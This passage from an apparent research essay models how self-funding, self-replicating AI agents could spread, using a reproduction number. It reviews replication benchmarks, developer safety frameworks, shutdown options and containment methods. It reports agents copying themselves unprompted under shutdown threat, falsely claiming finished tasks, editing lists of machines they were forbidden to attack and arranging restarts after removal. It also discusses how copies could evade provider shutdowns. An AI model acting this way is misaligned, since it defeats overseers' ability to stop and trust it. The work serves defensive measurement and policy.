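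Copies might earn more through crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue could end up committing fraud even if its developer intended nothing illegal. But victims complain to banks and the police, so copies that commit fraud probably won't last as long. Suppose a copy earns $120 a day from fraud and lasts five days on average. The surplus is $96 a day and R is still 2, but the population doubles every three and a half days instead of every three weeks.

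### Copies that compete for the same income

The example assumes that every copy can find $40 of work a day. If all the work these agents can do is worth $400,000 a day, there is enough for 10,000 copies. With more copies than that, the average copy would earn less than $40 a day.

| Copies | Income per copy per day | R |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | $40 | 2 |
| 11,000 | $36 | 1.5 |
| 12,500 | $32 | 1 |
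| 15,000 | $27 | 0.3 |

Growth stops at 12,500 copies, when each copy earns enough to cover its $24 daily running cost with $8 a day left over, which is just enough to replace itself once in 30 days. Twice as much work would support twice as many copies. Making copies last much longer would help less, because with more than about 16,700 copies, even ones that were never shut down couldn't cover their running costs.

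A worm uses up its susceptible hosts, but new paid work becomes available every day. The supply of fraud victims is more like a worm's supply of hosts, since victims run out of money or become more careful.

Self-funding copies also compete with lawful businesses that use the same models. A business doesn't keep losing its accounts, so it doesn't need the extra $8 a day and can make a profit at any price above $24. If enough businesses undercut the copies, prices fall below $32 and R falls below 1. The copies would then need cheaper computing, or work that lawful businesses won't do. This makes a large population funded by honest freelance work fairly unlikely, though it doesn't rule out one funded by crime.

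### Agents that run on a commercial model

Agents like OpenClaw consist of little more than a few text files and can query a commercial model through an API, which lets programs use the model on its provider's servers. Another copy then needs only a cheap server and access to an account. If this lowered the starting cost in the example from $240 to $24, R would rise from 2 to 20.

However, the formula assumes that shutdowns come one at a time, so a high R does not protect the copies from a provider that recognises them and closes all their accounts on the same day. Recognising them may be difficult, because a copy doing freelance programming looks much like a legitimate customer's coding agent. Similar instructions across many accounts might reveal the copies, but a copy can rewrite its instructions.

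Agents that use several providers are harder to stop. If three providers each serve a third of the copies and one closes the agents' accounts, the population would recover in about 12 days, even with the slower growth of the original example. Providers would therefore have to share information and act at about the same time.

Agents could also switch to an openly available model on a rented machine, where no API provider can cut them off. If that model is less capable, they would earn less, and losing only a fifth of their income would halve R in the example. The companies behind the best commercial models therefore have a lot of power over these agents, but they lose that power as open models become good enough for agents to pay for their own computing.

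### Whether anyone could shut such a population down

The 12,500 copies in the example would spend $300,000 a day on computing, or about $110 million a year. That much spending is hard to hide from cloud providers, banks and the police. To split it among thousands of small accounts, the copies would have to pass thousands of identity checks, and the owners of expensive GPUs have good reason to know who is using them. Copies in hiding would also have far less computing power than the leading AI companies, so they would struggle to keep up with the systems used against them. These are strong reasons to expect that governments and providers could keep such a population small.

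Qu and colleagues are less confident, because copies can spread across providers and countries and hold cryptocurrency in wallets that nobody can disable. The person who launched them may be anonymous or may have lost control, so the courts would have nobody to deter. They conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once AI systems can replicate reliably. It adds that copies better at earning money or avoiding detection will replace the others. In the formula, that means selection for higher income and a longer lifetime.

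*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes about 100,000 rogue copies running by November 2026. That month has passed and no such population has been found, but the incentive problem it describes is realistic. In the story, a cloud provider finds a leading AI model on its machines. Reporting it would probably mean confiscation without compensation, so someone there copies the weights and sells access to them. Other providers oppose strict identity checks because rogue copies are profitable customers.

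Much of this disagreement is about what counts as shutting a population down. Providers can stop growth without finding every copy, as long as they bring R below 1. In the example, closing accounts after an average of 12 days instead of 30 lowers R to 0.8. A $240 deposit on new accounts, returned after a few months, would bring R down to 1 at little cost to honest customers. Qu and colleagues suggest similar measures, including financial barriers to fully automated customers and monitoring for unusual patterns of server rental.

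Getting rid of the last copy is much harder. With an R of 0.8 and a 12-day lifetime, a population of 10,000 would take about a year and a half to die out, and anyone who still had the weights could start another. So Qu and colleagues are probably right that central control can't guarantee that no such agents exist, but they could still be kept rare.

Uneven enforcement weakens customer checks, because copies can choose where to rent and will tend to gather at the providers that check least. The reproduction number R then depends mostly on those providers, just as a worm's R depends mostly on neglected hosts. Strict checks elsewhere still help, because they limit the population to the number of machines that the lax providers can rent out.

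*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the US policy research organisation RAND, considers what governments could do in a much worse emergency, in which an AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It assesses three options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to destroy electronics, a global Internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system. Each has an uncertain chance of success and a serious risk of collateral damage. An Internet shutdown would cut off the copies' income and their access to commercial models, but copies with their own weights could start again once the connection returned. Governments are unlikely to take such steps against a few thousand copies doing freelance work or petty fraud, so the population might grow for a long time before any government considered doing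 so.

A government would also need to know who, if anyone, controlled the copies. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior US security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. That would be especially difficult with self-funding copies, because a criminal's agents, a state's agents and agents that nobody controls could all rent servers in the same way.

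*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. For the impossible cases, it calls for immediate investment in resilience, to limit what an AI could attack. Self-funding copies would belong in the costly category if affordable enforcement could keep R below 1, and would come closer to the impossible category if it couldn't. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger security for model weights, which could keep the most capable models from being used for self-funding copies. It's too late to secure the weights of openly released models, so the main controls on those are the price of computing, checks on new accounts and how quickly providers close suspicious accounts.

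## What current replication tests measure

Whether cloud providers need such controls soon depends on how close AI agents are to spreading on their own. Researchers study this with replication evaluations, controlled tests of whether an agent can copy itself or carry out the steps involved. The tests differ so much that a weak model can pass one while stronger models struggle with another.

### Separate skills in RepliBench

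AISI's *RepliBench* breaks down what an agent would need to replicate on the open Internet into parts small enough to test separately. It has 20 families of tasks in four domains: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining model weights, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. The agents work in a closed-off environment and mostly deal with simulated versions of outside services, such as a cloud provider's sign-up page.

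The score for each family is pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten tries. The best model in the first round, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest variants. Models could rent servers and handle cryptocurrency, but all of them failed an identity check that required a fake ID and a matching selfie.

Pass@10 is a generous standard. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time has a pass@10 of 50%. Suppose replication takes four such steps in a row. An agent with ten tries at each step completes all four about 6% of the time, while an agent with one try at each does so about once in 50,000 runs. Which figure is more realistic depends on what happens after a failed try, for example whether it alerts the machine's owner.

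One family of tests, called Recursive Replication, comes closer to testing sustained spread. The agent has to set up working copies of itself on a network of machines, and the test then checks whether a copy can do the same. Setting up copies was one of the two domains where models did worst.

Models may have failed some tasks because they were unwilling to do them. They sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it seems.

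### The rise from 5% to 60%

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The 60% figure is an average over separate tasks, so it doesn't necessarily mean that either model could copy itself in 60% of attempts. A model that always completes seven of the 11 tasks and never completes the other four averages 64%, but it can't replicate if any of those four is essential. The results for each domain somewhat resemble this pattern. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

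AISI had announced no newer replication figures on its blog by late October 2026, so the published trend is more than a year old and the true level is probably higher now. According to AISI's December report, open models are generally four to eight months behind commercial ones, so they may have reached 60% by spring 2026. AISI also found in 2026 that agents do better when evaluators give them more computing power, which suggests that the older scores were too low even for the models tested.

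### Complete copies in the Fudan studies

Researchers at Fudan University tested the copying process as a whole. In their first study, from December 2024, Llama 3.1 70B copied itself in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen2.5-72B in 9 of 10. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models, with ten trials each. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself but didn't explain how. A trial succeeded if a new copy of the model and its harness was running on the target and answering queries.

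Eleven of the 32 models could replicate themselves. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Some of the other 21 models may also have been able to, since a model with a 25% success rate would still fail ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time.

The main weakness of the set-up, as Air and colleagues point out, is that the agent had access to the target. The target was also a container (a lightweight virtual machine) on a server the researchers controlled. The agent didn't have to break in or pay for computing, but it still had to transfer the files, install missing software and start the programs, which is fairly routine command-line work.

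This probably explains much of the contrast with other tests. The strongest commercial models struggled with the copying tasks in RepliBench, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o (the safety document published with the model) reported no successes in 100 trials of replication tasks. Pan and colleagues also cite tests in which OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini completed only a few of the steps. They conclude that the companies were too optimistic, but their own agents had an easier task and a harness that made the model plan three steps ahead. Nobody has run the same models through all these tests, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

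Pan and colleagues also tried harder versions. In one, the target lacked software or disk space. In another, they told the agent to avoid being shut down. In a third, an agent working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to. They report successes in all three, which shows that this behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

### SOCK's combined score

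*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five tasks of increasing difficulty, from copying a file within a folder to placing a copy in a neighbouring container. The models completed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. The tasks involved copying a small program, not installing a model. The containers had only about a gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of any model tested.

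The benchmark combines several measurements into an "R-score" from 0 to 100, which has nothing to do with the reproduction number. With the published settings, the score for each task simplifies to

score = 100 × g × D × V × S × I / (1 + resource use)

Here g is 1 for a success and at most 0.5 for partial progress. D rises with the number of generations, V with speed, S with stealth, and I with the quality of reasoning and tool use. Resource use is relative to a budget. A model's final score is the geometric mean over the five tasks, so one very low score lowers it sharply.

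The score is a poor guide to ability, and the number of completed tasks is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all five tasks but scored 7.58, because it was slow and went over budget on two of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only two and scored 52.76. Claude's score seems to be an error. The tasks allow at most one generation of copies, which limits D to 0.78, so a model that fails three of five tasks can't score more than about 51.

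### Copying that nobody asked for

All these scores depend mainly on whether agents can copy themselves when told to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents do so unprompted (*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, 2025). They ran 21 models as services on a computing cluster, with ten trials per model on each of two tasks. One task was to keep response times acceptable as traffic rose, and the other was to keep the service available while an automated process shut down its instances. Neither instruction mentioned copying, but launching more instances of the service was an obvious solution to both.

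Zhang and colleagues define two measures. The overuse rate is the share of trials in which the agent creates more replicas than the task requires. The aggregate overuse count is the total number of replicas over all ten trials, including the necessary ones.

| Model | Overuse rate, traffic task | Replicas, traffic task | Overuse rate, shutdown task | Replicas, shutdown task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
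| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 66 | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 44 | 40% | 27 |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 | 30% | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 20 | 70% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 | 90% | 63 |

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial of the traffic task, so a test that recorded only success would have rated them equal. But Qwen made 6.6 replicas per trial and Claude made two. Counting replicas in this way is a real improvement, since spread depends on how many copies each copy makes. (Qwen's zero in the last column is doubtful, because the same table shows it launching new instances in eight of those ten trials.)

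Zhang and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that a threat to an agent's survival can override its safety training. The shutdown task told agents to ensure uninterrupted service, so launching spare instances was one way of following that instruction. Overuse may therefore reflect carelessness or caution as much as any tendency to self-replicate. The commercial models also ran on their developers' servers, so a new "replica" of Claude was another instance of a service and did not contain the model's weights.

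A variant that forbade agents from using the cluster's resources is better evidence about propensity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and o4-mini's rate fell from 90% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in all ten trials, according to the paper's table, although the text says the Claude models complied perfectly. When the researchers added a threat of shutdown, o4-mini replicated in three trials instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

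The paper also concludes that letting a model reason before it acts makes replication less risky. Reasoning did lower Qwen3-32B's overuse rate on the traffic task, from 100% to 80%, but on the shutdown task the rate was 70% with reasoning and 40% without. The paper gives the version without reasoning a higher combined risk score on the shutdown task, 0.85 against 0.70, but its formula can't produce more than 0.70 from an overuse rate of 40%. The two scores were probably swapped, in which case reasoning made Qwen3-32B riskier on that task.

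### The tests against the factors of sustained spread

The table includes the Palisade and Guan experiments for comparison. "Partly" means a test covers a related skill, or shows the factor without producing a usable rate.

| Test | Success per attempt | Repeat copying | Host pool | Reach | Survival under active removal | Generation time | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RepliBench* | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
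| Pan and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| SOCK, by Raizada and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Shanghai test, by Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Palisade test, by Air and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Guan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |

The columns for host pool and reach are almost empty because these two factors depend mostly on the world's computers and networks. No laboratory test of a model can measure them, so that would require surveys of real machines. The one "partly" is for the Fudan trials on poorly equipped machines, which bear on how many kinds of computer could run a copy.

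The column for active removal overstates how much current tests cover it. RepliBench and SOCK test whether an agent can keep a program running, but with no defender trying to stop it. The Fudan shutdown trials produced examples but no usable rate. The Shanghai shutdown task comes closest to testing active removal, because an automated process removes instances. Agents could escape it by moving their service to a separate deployment, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in 70% of trials and o4-mini never did. But the process didn't search for the moved copies, whereas a security team would.

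Current tests also cover generation time poorly, although this should be the easiest gap to fix. SOCK records the time to the first copy but merges it into the overall score. Palisade timed one chain of three hops.

These gaps make it impossible to calculate a reproduction number from any of the tests. The tests estimate the success rate, but the reproduction number also depends on how many suitable targets a copy can try before someone removes it, and the columns needed to estimate that are mostly empty.

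### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

AI companies use capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their safety frameworks set thresholds, and a model that fails the relevant tests counts as below them. Anthropic and OpenAI both used to have a threshold for replication. Palisade reports that neither company still does, and the companies' documents support this.

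The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of which mentions replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that automates research. In 2024, Anthropic downgraded replication from a threshold to a checkpoint, which would only prompt further tests and preparation. According to the policy's change log, the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about possible threats, but then decided that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" didn't require the stricter safeguards.

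OpenAI's first framework treated self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* instead listed autonomous replication and adaptation as a research category. The *Preparedness Framework* uses that label for areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

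The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change. By thezvi's account, OpenAI argued that the risk was "insufficiently mature" to track, and that replication matters only alongside some particular danger from the model. Thezvi replied that autonomy was advancing quickly and that RepliBench, published the same week, showed models getting close to replication.

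The history of worms supports the companies' view that the ability to make a copy isn't a severe harm in itself, since most self-copying programs never spread widely. But Anthropic's reason applied only to the levels of ability it first considered, and its current policy names no higher level at which replication would count. If OpenAI objects that the risk is hard to measure, that is a reason to build better tests. The Palisade results from 2026 also make the charge of immaturity harder to defend than it was in 2025.

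The frameworks still cover parts of the problem. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, under the same framework that no longer tracks replication. A model that is better at breaking into computers would also be better at one step of replication. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet regulatory obligations, covers loss of control, which would naturally include a self-copying agent. Anthropic has shifted its attention to automated research, and wrote in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for that ability.

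### The case for testing the parts

Tests of separate steps can use simulated banks and cloud providers, and they don't need a network of GPU servers. They are also safer, because most of them never create a working replica. Safety matters more now that agents sometimes act outside the limits of a test. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

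Component tests can also give an earlier warning than tests of the whole process. Suppose replication takes five steps, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at four of them and 2% of the time at the fifth. It completes the whole process in about 1.3% of attempts, so ten full trials would most likely all fail. Separate tests would show that the fifth step was the only major obstacle. If the next model reached 50% on that step, the overall rate would rise to about 33%.

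Copying was an obstacle of this kind for Claude Opus 4 in the Palisade tests. RepliBench warned in April 2025 that replication could soon emerge. Air and colleagues demonstrated a complete replication chain 13 months later, though on easy targets.

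## What a test of sustained spread should measure

Tests of separate steps can give an early warning, but measuring sustained spread requires a reproduction number (R). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead measures self-replication risk by how often an agent completes the copying sequence. An agent that completes it 40% of the time would have an R of 0.4 if each copy made one attempt and 40 if each made 100.

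Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* about unsafe behaviour that passes between running agents. They call R0 "a deployment parameter to estimate" and say that a one-step benchmark can't provide it. Crawley and Tanaka propose "ecological red teaming", controlled tests of whether a population of agents would grow. The fuller plan below is inferred from worm research and the experiments with AI agents, except where it names a source.

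### Six quantities to record

| Quantity | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per copy | Every target a copy tries before its removal, including those it abandons | Sets how many chances it has to spread |
| Success per attempt, by generation | Working copies divided by attempts, separately for the original, its copies and their copies | Shows whether later copies get worse |
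| Offspring per copy | The number of working copies each copy launches, including zero | The average is R, and the variation affects early extinction |
| Generation time | The time from a copy's start to the start of each of its copies | Sets how fast defenders must respond |
| Survival under a stated defence | The time until removal, and whether the host can catch the worm again | Limits the number of attempts |
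| Dependence on shared services | Which copies stop when a model server, download site or account goes offline | One shutdown might stop many copies |

All six depend on what counts as a copy. Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system only if it is active and can help add more. Moving weights to a machine or restarting a process doesn't count by itself, and an agent that controls several helpers counts as one. They took this definition partly from botnet research, which distinguishes a machine that attackers have broken into from one that has joined the botnet. A replication test could also give each copy an identifier that it can't change, so that no copy is counted twice, much as the Torpig researchers counted infected machines by their identifiers.

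Dependence on shared services should be tested separately. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that no single machine was essential, but in the main runs every copy's queries passed through the first machine, so switching it off would have stopped every copy. The design might still work as intended when copies run on separate GPUs, but the main runs can't confirm that. A direct test would disconnect one service at a time and measure R again.

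Offspring counts also need to record the type of each copy and the type of agent that made it. Wu and colleagues use the next-generation matrix, a table from epidemiology that lists how many new cases of each type one case of each type produces. R0 is the table's largest eigenvalue. When Claude Opus 4.6 copies Qwen, as in the tests by Air and colleagues, no copy makes another Opus. With ten targets per agent, R0 is therefore the 0.6 to 0.9 copies that each Qwen copy would make, even though the initial Opus agent would make about eight.

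The same mathematics gives the average size of an outbreak that stays below the threshold. Here that average is 8.1/(1 − R0), or roughly 22 to 66 Qwen copies before the line dies out. Testers should report this average as well as R0, since 66 working copies on other people's servers would be a serious incident.

### How many attempts a copy needs

Guan and colleagues report a 44% success rate for gaining control of a vulnerable machine and an 88% success rate for then launching a copy. Together, these rates mean that about 39% of attempts on vulnerable machines produce a running copy, so each copy must make about 2.6 such attempts in its lifetime to replace itself. If only 5% of machines are vulnerable and the copy spreads its attempts evenly across all machines, it must make about 52.

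The paper's counts for individual machines give 34% instead of 44%. The percentages listed beside those counts are often higher than the counts imply. For example, one machine has 13 successes in 18 attempts but a listed rate of 81%, which would be correct for 16 attempts. The listed percentages may leave out attempts that agents never finished. They average 48% across the 33 machines.

| Basis for the rate | Attempts that gain control | Attempts that yield a copy | Attempts needed if every machine is vulnerable | Attempts needed if 5% are |
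|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over machines | 48% | 42% | 2.4 | 48 |
| Figure in the paper's text | 44% | 39% | 2.6 | 52 |
| Attempts implied by the listed percentages | 39% | 34% | 2.9 | 59 |
| All listed attempts, counting copies directly | 34% | 31% | 3.3 | 65 |

The average over machines is probably the best guide to the start of an outbreak in a large network, where most of a copy's targets are new. The totals give extra weight to difficult machines, because agents kept returning to them. But choosing between the average and the totals changes the answer by less than a factor of 1.5, while the share of vulnerable machines changes it by a factor of 20.

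Target selection can greatly reduce the work a copy must do to replace itself. The figure of 52 attempts assumes that a copy spends as long on a well-protected machine as on a vulnerable one. If it instead gives up on protected machines after a tenth of that time, the 19 it meets for each vulnerable machine together take as long as 1.9 full attempts. It then needs about 7.5 attempts' worth of work to replace itself. A test should therefore include protected machines and record how long agents spend on them. If every machine in the test is vulnerable, the results can't distinguish an agent that would spend days on a protected machine from one that would move on in minutes.

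Retries can raise or lower R. If a copy tries every machine up to three times and has a 39% chance each time, it succeeds on 77% of the vulnerable ones. It then has to visit 26 machines instead of 52, but it makes about 77 attempts, up from 52, because it also tries each protected machine three times. Retrying therefore helps a copy that can reach few machines and hurts one that has little time. It also helps less when an attempt that fails once is likely to fail again. On the two hardest machines in the Guan experiment, agents succeeded in only 2 of 103 attempts.

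### R as a function of the environment

Removal determines how many of those attempts a copy gets to make. The agents in the Guan experiment made about 66 attempts in each week-long run, or 9.5 a day. Each run could send about ten queries to the model at once, whereas a single A100, one of the two types of GPU that the researchers used, could handle about three. If attempts rise in proportion to computing capacity, a copy with one A100 would make about 2.8 a day. Then

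R = 2.8 × days until removal × share of machines that are vulnerable × 0.39

| Vulnerable machines | R if copies last 1 day | R if they last 14 days | R if they last 90 days | Lifetime at which R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 15 | 99 | 0.9 days |
| 20% | 0.2 | 3.1 | 20 | 4.5 days |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 18 days |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 91 days |

The same agent has an R of 0.01 in one environment and 99 in another, so a single number would mean very little. Defenders can also use a table like this to see what they would have to do. If copies last 14 days, the median detection time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, R crosses 1 when about 6.5% of machines are vulnerable. An organisation with a higher share of vulnerable machines would have to find intruders sooner or fix some of its weaknesses to keep R below 1.

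These values are rough because they come from a 2025 model on machines without active defences, and attempts on protected machines might take more or less time than average. A report should show how far the crossing point could move. For example, counting all the listed attempts moves it from 18 to 23 days when 5% of machines are vulnerable.

Segmentation limits R in a way the formula leaves out. If a copy can reach only 20 other machines and 5% are vulnerable, it has one vulnerable target on average, so R can't exceed 1 however long the copy lasts. If 20% are vulnerable, the limit is 4. The table should therefore vary the number of machines within reach, as well as the share that are vulnerable and the time until removal.

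The table should also state which defensive settings were on, since a single isolation setting was enough to stop prompt-borne spread in *AgentWorm*.

### How many trials are enough

An agent that never succeeds in a test may still be able to spread. If its true success rate were 10%, it would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, so zero successes in 30 attempts is just about compatible with a rate near 10%. At that rate, a copy with ten suitable targets has an R of 1. The table gives the highest success rate consistent with each published result, using the same reasoning and the usual 95% confidence level.

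| Published result | Highest plausible success rate | Targets at which that rate gives R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 (models that failed in the Fudan study) | 26% | 4 |
| 0 of 25 (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in the Palisade tests) | 11% | 9 |
| 0 of 47 (GPT-5 in the Palisade tests) | 6% | 16 |
| 0 of 85 (GPT-5.1 in the Palisade tests) | 3.5% | 29 |
| 0 of 100 (GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests) | 3% | 34 |

As a rule of thumb, ruling out an R above 1 takes about three failed trials, and no successes, for each target a copy would have, so a copy with 50 targets calls for about 150 trials. The test targets must also resemble the real ones, because this calculation doesn't correct for test targets that are too easy or too hard.

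Measuring a decline between generations takes more trials. The first-hop rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was 19%. A test would need about 210 runs in each generation to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to half that rate. Air and colleagues had 47 runs at the first hop and 114 at the second, excluding refusals. A test should also draw the targets for every generation at random from the same set, because otherwise a decline could be due to harder targets rather than worse copies.

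An estimate of R, the average number of offspring per copy, is less certain when a few copies do most of the spreading. If offspring follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, observing about 100 copies gives R to within 0.2. Epidemiologists describe unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k, which is smaller when fewer cases cause most of the spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* calculates k for infected AI assistants and cites estimates of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19. At k = 0.3, the same precision would take more than 400 copies.

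A success rate should leave out runs that failed for technical reasons. A set-up error made one machine in the Guan network impossible to exploit in 10 of the 15 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs from that machine's rate. Wu and colleagues also exclude technical failures instead of counting them as safe. Refusals are different because they can end a real line of copies, so a report should give the success rate both with and without them.

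### When the test ends too soon

A chain of copies can stop because the agent failed or because the experiment ended. *Share-Borne AI Virus* uses a method from medical statistics to separate these cases. It treats a chain as cut short if the run ended within three time steps of its deepest transmission, or if every assistant was already infected. By this rule, 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended too soon to show where the chain would have stopped. In the raw counts, 76% of that model's runs reached a fourth hop. After correcting for the runs that were cut short, the paper estimates that 85% would still have been spreading at the seventh.

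Offspring counts need a similar correction. In a seven-day test, a copy launched on the sixth day has only one day to reproduce, and treating that day as its complete lifetime makes R look too low. The simplest fix is to calculate R only from copies whose whole lifetimes fall within the test.

A quiet period doesn't prove that an outbreak is over. In one *Share-Borne AI Virus* run, a line of infections paused for 23 time steps and then reached five more assistants, because infected files were still in circulation. For agents that break into machines, stolen passwords or a forgotten copy could restart the spread in the same way.

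### Testing safely

Wu and colleagues measured parts of the process separately. They tested whether agents would continue harmful work that another agent seemed to have started, using 20 scenarios and a supply of prepared examples. In the four main sets of tests, agents took the harmful action in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks with an unfinished harmful example. They also tested whether information could pass between supposedly independent test environments. They say that these results don't demonstrate an outbreak, and that measuring the contact and recovery rates would require experiments on a monitored cluster of agents.

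The same approach would work for self-replication. One experiment could measure break-ins on machines that can't run a model, and another could measure installation on machines the agent can already access. Guan and colleagues used the second method for their GPU tests. Surveys of real networks could provide the number of hosts, and defenders' records could show the time until removal. A simulation would then estimate R from these figures, without a large population of live copies.

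Combining separate results assumes that the parts don't affect each other, but they may. For example, an agent that breaks in noisily might get caught before it can install anything. Checking the simulation's predictions therefore requires at least one contained experiment with the complete process.

That experiment could follow one copy at a time. Researchers would put an agent in a fresh network with many possible targets, count the working copies it makes before its scheduled removal, and then stop all the copies. They would restart a randomly chosen copy in another fresh network. Repeating this would measure offspring in each generation without letting the population grow or run out of targets. The method resembles the use of saved machine states in the Palisade tests, but each copy would have many targets instead of one. It couldn't measure cooperation between copies, which would need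 separate tests with larger groups.

The experiment can also include removal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an updated version of the 2025 report, describes a test in which an automated process periodically scales down the agent's services. A test of R could switch off infected hosts at several average rates, with and without patching them, and find the rate at which R falls below 1. It should also check that removed copies stay removed. In two of the Guan runs, agents arranged for a copy to restart after someone stopped it, without being told to.

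Containment has to be outside the agents' control. The agents in Guan and colleagues' study sometimes edited a list of machines they weren't supposed to attack, but the real barriers ran on the computers hosting the virtual network, where agents couldn't change them. These barriers blocked outside traffic and supplied saved copies of software downloads instead of a live Internet connection. The researchers recommend that experts review containment separately from the scientific work, with minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown.

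Before they start, researchers also need to check that the isolation works. Wu and colleagues found that two containers created by a common tool for testing coding agents could exchange information under its default settings. Another tool put its containers on separate networks and blocked this kind of contact. Hidden contact is a safety risk, and it also undermines the statistics, because 30 runs that share discoveries aren't 30 independent trials. Wu and colleagues cite a large-scale case, in which an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found roughly 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board used by OpenAI agents, about 700 of which took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face.

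Agents' own logs are weak evidence, so Guan and colleagues published a result only when the logs matched what they found by inspecting the machines separately. Wu and colleagues kept a protected record of each agent's actions and used this record, rather than the agent's description, to decide whether the agent had done harm.

### Objections to using R for AI agents

R depends on the harness, the network and the defenders as well as the model, so a company can't test a model once and report a single R. It could instead report a table of R for several stated environments. Two models can be compared fairly in the same environment, and a safety policy could set a threshold for R in that environment. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards if R could exceed 1 on a network where 5% of machines are vulnerable and owners remove intruders after 14 days.

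A harder problem is that agents may raise their own R by sharing passwords, learning from failed attempts or cooperating, so R could start below 1 and rise above it. Measuring R separately for each generation of copies would detect some of these changes. To address cooperation, Crawley and Tanaka propose population pacing, in which developers gradually deploy larger groups of agents, measure how ability changes with group size, and repeat the estimate for each new generation of models.

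Population pacing could require a lot of testing. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustrative example, the success rate of a shared attempt rises from 10% with 16 agents to only about 12% with 32. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,300 trials at each size. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take about 270 trials at each size, and 256 is still below the 463 agents at which their example population starts to grow. But the larger trials alone would involve nearly 70,000 agents. The real benefit of cooperation might be much greater, and so easier to detect. If it is as small as in the example, tests on small groups will miss it, and developers should treat a reassuring R from such tests with caution.

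The environment may change faster than anyone can test, as new flaws appear and repair times shift. Separating the agent's figures from the environment's helps, because analysts can update the share of vulnerable machines or the removal time without repeating the laboratory work. But a new defence may also change how often an agent succeeds, so developers should date their results and repeat at least some trials when the model or common defences change substantially.

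Publishing thresholds might also help attackers. A report that an agent has an R of 0.9, held back mainly by one step, would show a criminal what to improve. Guan and colleagues faced a similar problem and withheld details of their worm's design, while planning to give vetted researchers access. For tests of R, developers could publish the methods, the uncertainty and the response times that defenders need, and share the step-by-step failure rates only with vetted researchers and governments. Others would find the results harder to check, but defenders can use a target such as "remove intruders within 18 days" without knowing which step the agent fails at most often. Knowing that step would help an attacker much more than knowing the target.
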